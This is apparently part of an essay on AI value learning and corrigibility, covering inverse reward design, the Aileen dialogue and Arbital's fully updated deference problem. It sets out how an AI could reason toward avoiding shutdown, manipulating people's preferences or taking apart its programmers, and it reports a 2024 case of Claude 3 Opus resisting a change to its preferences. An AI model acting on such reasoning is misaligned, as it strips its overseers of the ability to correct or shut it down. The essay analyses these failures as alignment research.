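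Programmers' horror at an AI's decision doesn't always mean the AI is mistaken. Selfish programmers might build an AI that becomes more intelligent and chooses altruism, and they might be horrified because they won't rule the world. Aileen asks how to tell this case from one in which the AI is mistaken. The programmer answers that the selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas programmers in the other case would still think the AI was mistaken.

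The programmer wants Aileen to lean towards the humans in such a dispute until she is much more capable. If she wrongly gives way, they can probably repair the damage later, but they can't if she wrongly refuses. Aileen objects that an AI with faulty foundations would conclude from them that it was right, and that she could obey the rule only by distorting her reasoning. The programmer suggests that she remember that any statement might be false. She replies that general doubt gives her little reason to lean towards the programmers in particular.

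The programmer then argues that if Aileen is right to disagree, she will probably still be able to see the mistake after cooperating for a while, so she loses little by waiting. Aileen accepts this and concludes for herself that if the programmers start to contradict what they once told her about recognising mistakes, just to get her to agree, they are more likely than she is to be wrong.

The conversation describes the agent Yudkowsky wanted but isn't evidence that anyone can build one. He remarks that programmers who find themselves having this conversation are in serious trouble, because an AI that can follow it should have learned all this much earlier. He was still tentatively confident in the design at the time, but he has since told readers to treat his writing from 2001 and earlier as obsolete.

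### Where the tracing has to stop

An agent that judges its goals by their causes must treat some causes as good. Yudkowsky thinks people rely on a rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The rule helps catch errors, and it resembles the suspicion that a value can be no better than whatever produced it.

The rule invalidates every goal if it is applied without limit. The agent's goals came from its programmers, whose own values came from upbringing and evolution, and evolution began with chemicals that had no purposes. So either no goal is valid, or at some point a cause without validity had a valid effect. Yudkowsky replies that if the rule removes every reason to prefer one thing to another, it also removes the reason to apply the rule. He admits that he is "still slightly shaky" on how to complete the answer.

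He proposes instead that the agent judge each part of its values, and its own history, by the rest of its values. No principle may justify itself, though several may support one another. People judge their own values in much the same way, and the method has the same limit for the agent as for them. The agent can find an error in one part of its values if the rest are sound, but it can't use this method to show that its values as a whole are worth having.

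The result also depends on whose intentions the agent traces. Yudkowsky didn't want it to depend on the quirks of one programming team, so he wanted the agent to rely on what nearly all people share. He argued that if everyone's wishes were added together, selfish wishes would largely cancel out because each person favours someone different, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another. He gives no data for this. Favouritism towards one's own group would cancel less completely. If 70% of people belong to one group and 30% to another, and all favour their own, the sum still favours the larger group.

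### Treating a written reward as evidence

A later proposal uses a calculation instead of tracing reasons. A reward function scores a robot's actions, and the robot chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat the function as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it based on the setting she wrote it for.

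The paper compares this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the robot interprets its reward by considering what other rewards the designer could have written and how well each would have worked.

Let *r* be the reward as written, *r\** the reward the designer really has in mind, and *M* the training setting. Let *V* be the average amount of true reward the robot would earn in *M* by following *r*. The central assumption is:

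P(r | r\*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula makes a designer more likely to write a reward that would get her what she wants in training. The number β measures how good she is at this, and at β = 0 she writes rewards at random. The robot then reasons backwards with Bayes' theorem:

P(r\* | r, M) ∝ P(r | r\*, M) × P(r\*)

Suppose the designer can write only two rewards, one that penalises walking on grass and one that ignores grass. If she dislikes grass, the robot's behaviour in training is worth 3 to her with the penalty and 1 without it. If she doesn't care about grass, it is worth 2 with the penalty, because detours waste time, and 3 without it. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass writes the penalty with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and one who doesn't care writes it with probability e² ÷ (e² + e³) = 0.27. A robot that began with even odds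 and then saw the penalty should be 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%, sure that she dislikes grass. With β = 3, it should be 95% sure.

### The lava

Now suppose the robot meets lava, which the designer never thought of. No route in training crossed lava, so *V* is the same whether she is indifferent to lava or counts it as −100, and she was equally likely to write the same reward in either case. The written reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about how she values lava. If the robot began with even odds, its odds are still even.

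A shortcut across the lava would save time worth 2. The expected value of taking it is 2 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × −100) = −48, so the robot goes around the lava. A robot that took the written reward literally would take the shortcut, because that reward includes no penalty for lava and the shortcut would be worth 2.

The refusal depends on the robot's initial probabilities. If the robot gave only a 1% probability to the −100, the shortcut would be worth 2 − 1 = 1 and the robot would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward amounts to planning with the average of the possible rewards, which ignores how uncertain the robot is. Their robot instead samples rewards that the designer might have meant and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. It will avoid lava even if it thinks a penalty is unlikely, as long as the sample includes a reward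 that penalises lava. But it will also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

The method was tested in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that reasoned about its designer ran into lava less often than the robot that took its reward literally. It also coped better when lava looked like the target to one of its two sensors and like grass to the other. The sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't tell which one the designer had meant it to trust, and it therefore went to a target that both recognised.

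The results were similar when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements. The task became much harder when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because that program could mistake lava for the target. The designer in these experiments was simulated, so the results don't show how well the assumption about *V* describes real people.

The method treats designers' mistakes as random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake every time. It also fails if the robot's list of possible true rewards contains nothing close to the right one. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), likewise requires the robot to start with a probability for each possible true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the robot more evidence by having designers write a separate reward for each of several settings.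 The robot treats each reward as an observation and combines them. If one of those settings had contained lava, the designer would have had a reason to include it in the reward.

### Knowing what was meant and not caring

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would need none of this, because it would know what its makers meant. The essay considers a machine that sets out to make people happy by forcibly rewiring their brains so that they enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. If a person suggested this, most people would think it a sign of insanity, so the essay asks what strange definition of intelligence would let us call the machine superintelligent.

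The usual reply is that a genie can know what a wish meant and not care. In the expected-utility model, knowledge of someone's intentions is part of the agent's beliefs, and it affects the agent's actions only if the agent wants something that depends on those intentions. A con man may understand what his victim wants better than the victim's family does, and use that understanding to take the victim's money.

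The makers also can't simply tell a machine to adopt the values they meant once it is intelligent enough to understand them, because they have to give that instruction to an early version that may not yet understand it. If they give the early version a few signs for recognising the right values, and one of the signs is slightly wrong, the later version may understand the mistake perfectly and still follow the sign. The makers can't ask the finished machine how they should have built it, because they need the answer before they build it.

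The dopamine machine doesn't have to misunderstand anybody, though the critic is right that it would be strange and that a machine which misunderstood everything people said would not be very dangerous. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that an AI will fix whatever counts as a flaw by its own current standards, so a gap between its goals and its makers' intentions counts only if it already cares about those intentions. The same page rejects the idea of tricking an AI into goodness by convincing it that it already wants a wonderful future, because an AI able to rebuild itself so thoroughly would probably notice the trick.

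### An agent that has finished learning

If the makers do get an agent to care about what they intended, then while it is unsure what they intended, it has a reason to listen to them and even to let them switch it off. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that this reason may not last.

In the entry's example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that humans know which. It begins to act on the first, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that the first must be wrong. The other two are now equally likely to be correct, and no course of action scores well on both.

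Suppose the best compromise between the two remaining functions is worth 40 whichever is right, and that humans, acting on the right one, would achieve 60. The AI then does better to let them switch it off than to act on the compromise, even if it thinks they are clumsy. But it could instead avoid the switch, study people until it knows which function is right, and then act on that function with its greater abilities, for a result worth 90. Unless the study reduces that value by more than 30, this is better than being switched off. An AI that can foresee this has a reason from the start to resist being switched off.

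Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people doesn't help. It was willing to switch off only because it expected people to act on the right function, and if they do, it can learn the function from their behaviour. If it thinks their behaviour has nothing to do with the right function, it has no reason to let them decide whether to switch it off.

If the AI's way of learning reliably led it to what people really value, they would have much less need to correct it, as Arbital accepts. The danger is that its way of learning is itself mistaken. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about this dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure what the colour is, so it has a reason to consult people. When they protest that they don't want paperclips, it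 can't treat the protest as evidence against paperclips, because every goal it considers possible involves them. The lava robot would be in the same position if its list of possible rewards left out the true one.

The makers want an agent that doubts its way of learning as well as its conclusions. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* (corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its makers correct it) describes an agent that regards itself as incomplete and the people outside it as trying to complete it. According to the entry, this is "not a default behavior". An agent with a simple kind of uncertainty averages over the possibilities and does whatever comes out best. If it believes that the answer depends on its programmers, a powerful enough agent might take them apart to learn everything about them, then carry on without them. The entry still suggests that the right attitude could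 have a simple core, which an agent might find by imagining that it was building another agent, was prone to error itself, and wanted that agent to let it correct its mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reached a similar view after years of work. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page of the companion to their 2025 book, describes workshops at which mathematicians looked for an agent that learns preferences from people and avoids several failures. The agent might remove the part of itself that learns, or manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also work out what preferences it would end up with, adopt them immediately, and ignore people's frantic attempts to say that they had made a mistake. Nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that none exists, since far fewer people have worked on this problem than on string theory.

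This helps to explain why an agent like Aileen doesn't arise by default. Like the daughter offered the pill, an agent normally has reason to refuse a change to its goals, so it needs a special reason to welcome one. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to give it one by teaching it how its programmers might have gone wrong. The later work suggests that an agent can learn such lessons and still treat the way it learns them as beyond correction.

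### Whether such an agent is an exception to indifference

The lava robot takes into account that its designer wrote the reward for a map without lava, but only as evidence about what she wants. An agent can use its history this way and still be indifferent to the origin of its values. If the designer told the robot that lava counts as −100, it would no longer need to consider the map.

Although the robot is uncertain about what its designer really wanted, it has a fixed aim of bringing that about. This aim is a terminal value, but an unusual one because it refers to the person who made the robot. The robot doesn't ask whether it should have this aim. If it learned that a careless student had copied the aim from another project, it would still try to do what its designer wanted, unless that meant dropping the aim.

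Yudkowsky's agent is a harder case, because it discounts a goal for having come from an error, which seems to treat history in itself as a reason. He even wanted the agent to be able to give up causal validity semantics if its programmers came to regret it. But the agent would do so because causal validity semantics gives their regret weight. The cheesecake machine could fully believe that its programmers had the same regret and still keep making cheesecake. Yudkowsky concedes as much when he says that the causal link between people and an AI doesn't prove that the AI should serve a human purpose.

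These agents probably care about their origins because somebody made them care, so they are not a counterexample to the claim that an agent can know its history and be unmoved by it. They do show that a terminal value can be open to correction by facts about its history if it refers to what somebody intended. This makes a large practical difference to anyone who may need to shut such an agent down.

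The daughter's tourists are rather like the lava. Her parents taught her in a shop where customers came back, so they never had to say whether the rule also covered strangers who wouldn't. Their lessons would have been the same whether they meant "be honest" or "be honest because it keeps customers." If she wanted to carry out her parents' intentions, she would now be unsure what to do, and she could telephone and ask. If they told her to overcharge the tourists, she would do it. In fact she would be shocked, because she wants not to cheat. An agent designed to follow its makers' intentions is only as good as those intentions, which is why Yudkowsky wanted his agent to look beyond its programmers.

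### Values that come from training

All these designs assume that somebody writes down the agent's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this assumption to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. Developers of current AI systems don't write goals in this form. They train a system on examples, and it may develop preferences that nobody asked for. There may be no written reward to interpret, though the developers still had intentions that the system could learn about.

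Agents built from language models might question their goals without being designed to, because they reason in words and can reason about themselves. Such an agent could discover that its goals differ from what its developers intended, but this discovery would not ensure that it sided with the developers. In a 2024 experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences.

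Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a constitution in 2026 describing the character it wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic hopes that a model's choices can be its own even though training shaped them, since everyone's character comes from somewhere. This is close to Frankfurt's view that what counts is whether the agent now stands behind its values. Anthropic also recognises that training affects whether a model endorses the constitution, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. The earlier arithmetic about the daughter's upbringing supports this caution. If training would have produced the same endorsement of a worse document, the endorsement is very weak evidence that this one is good.
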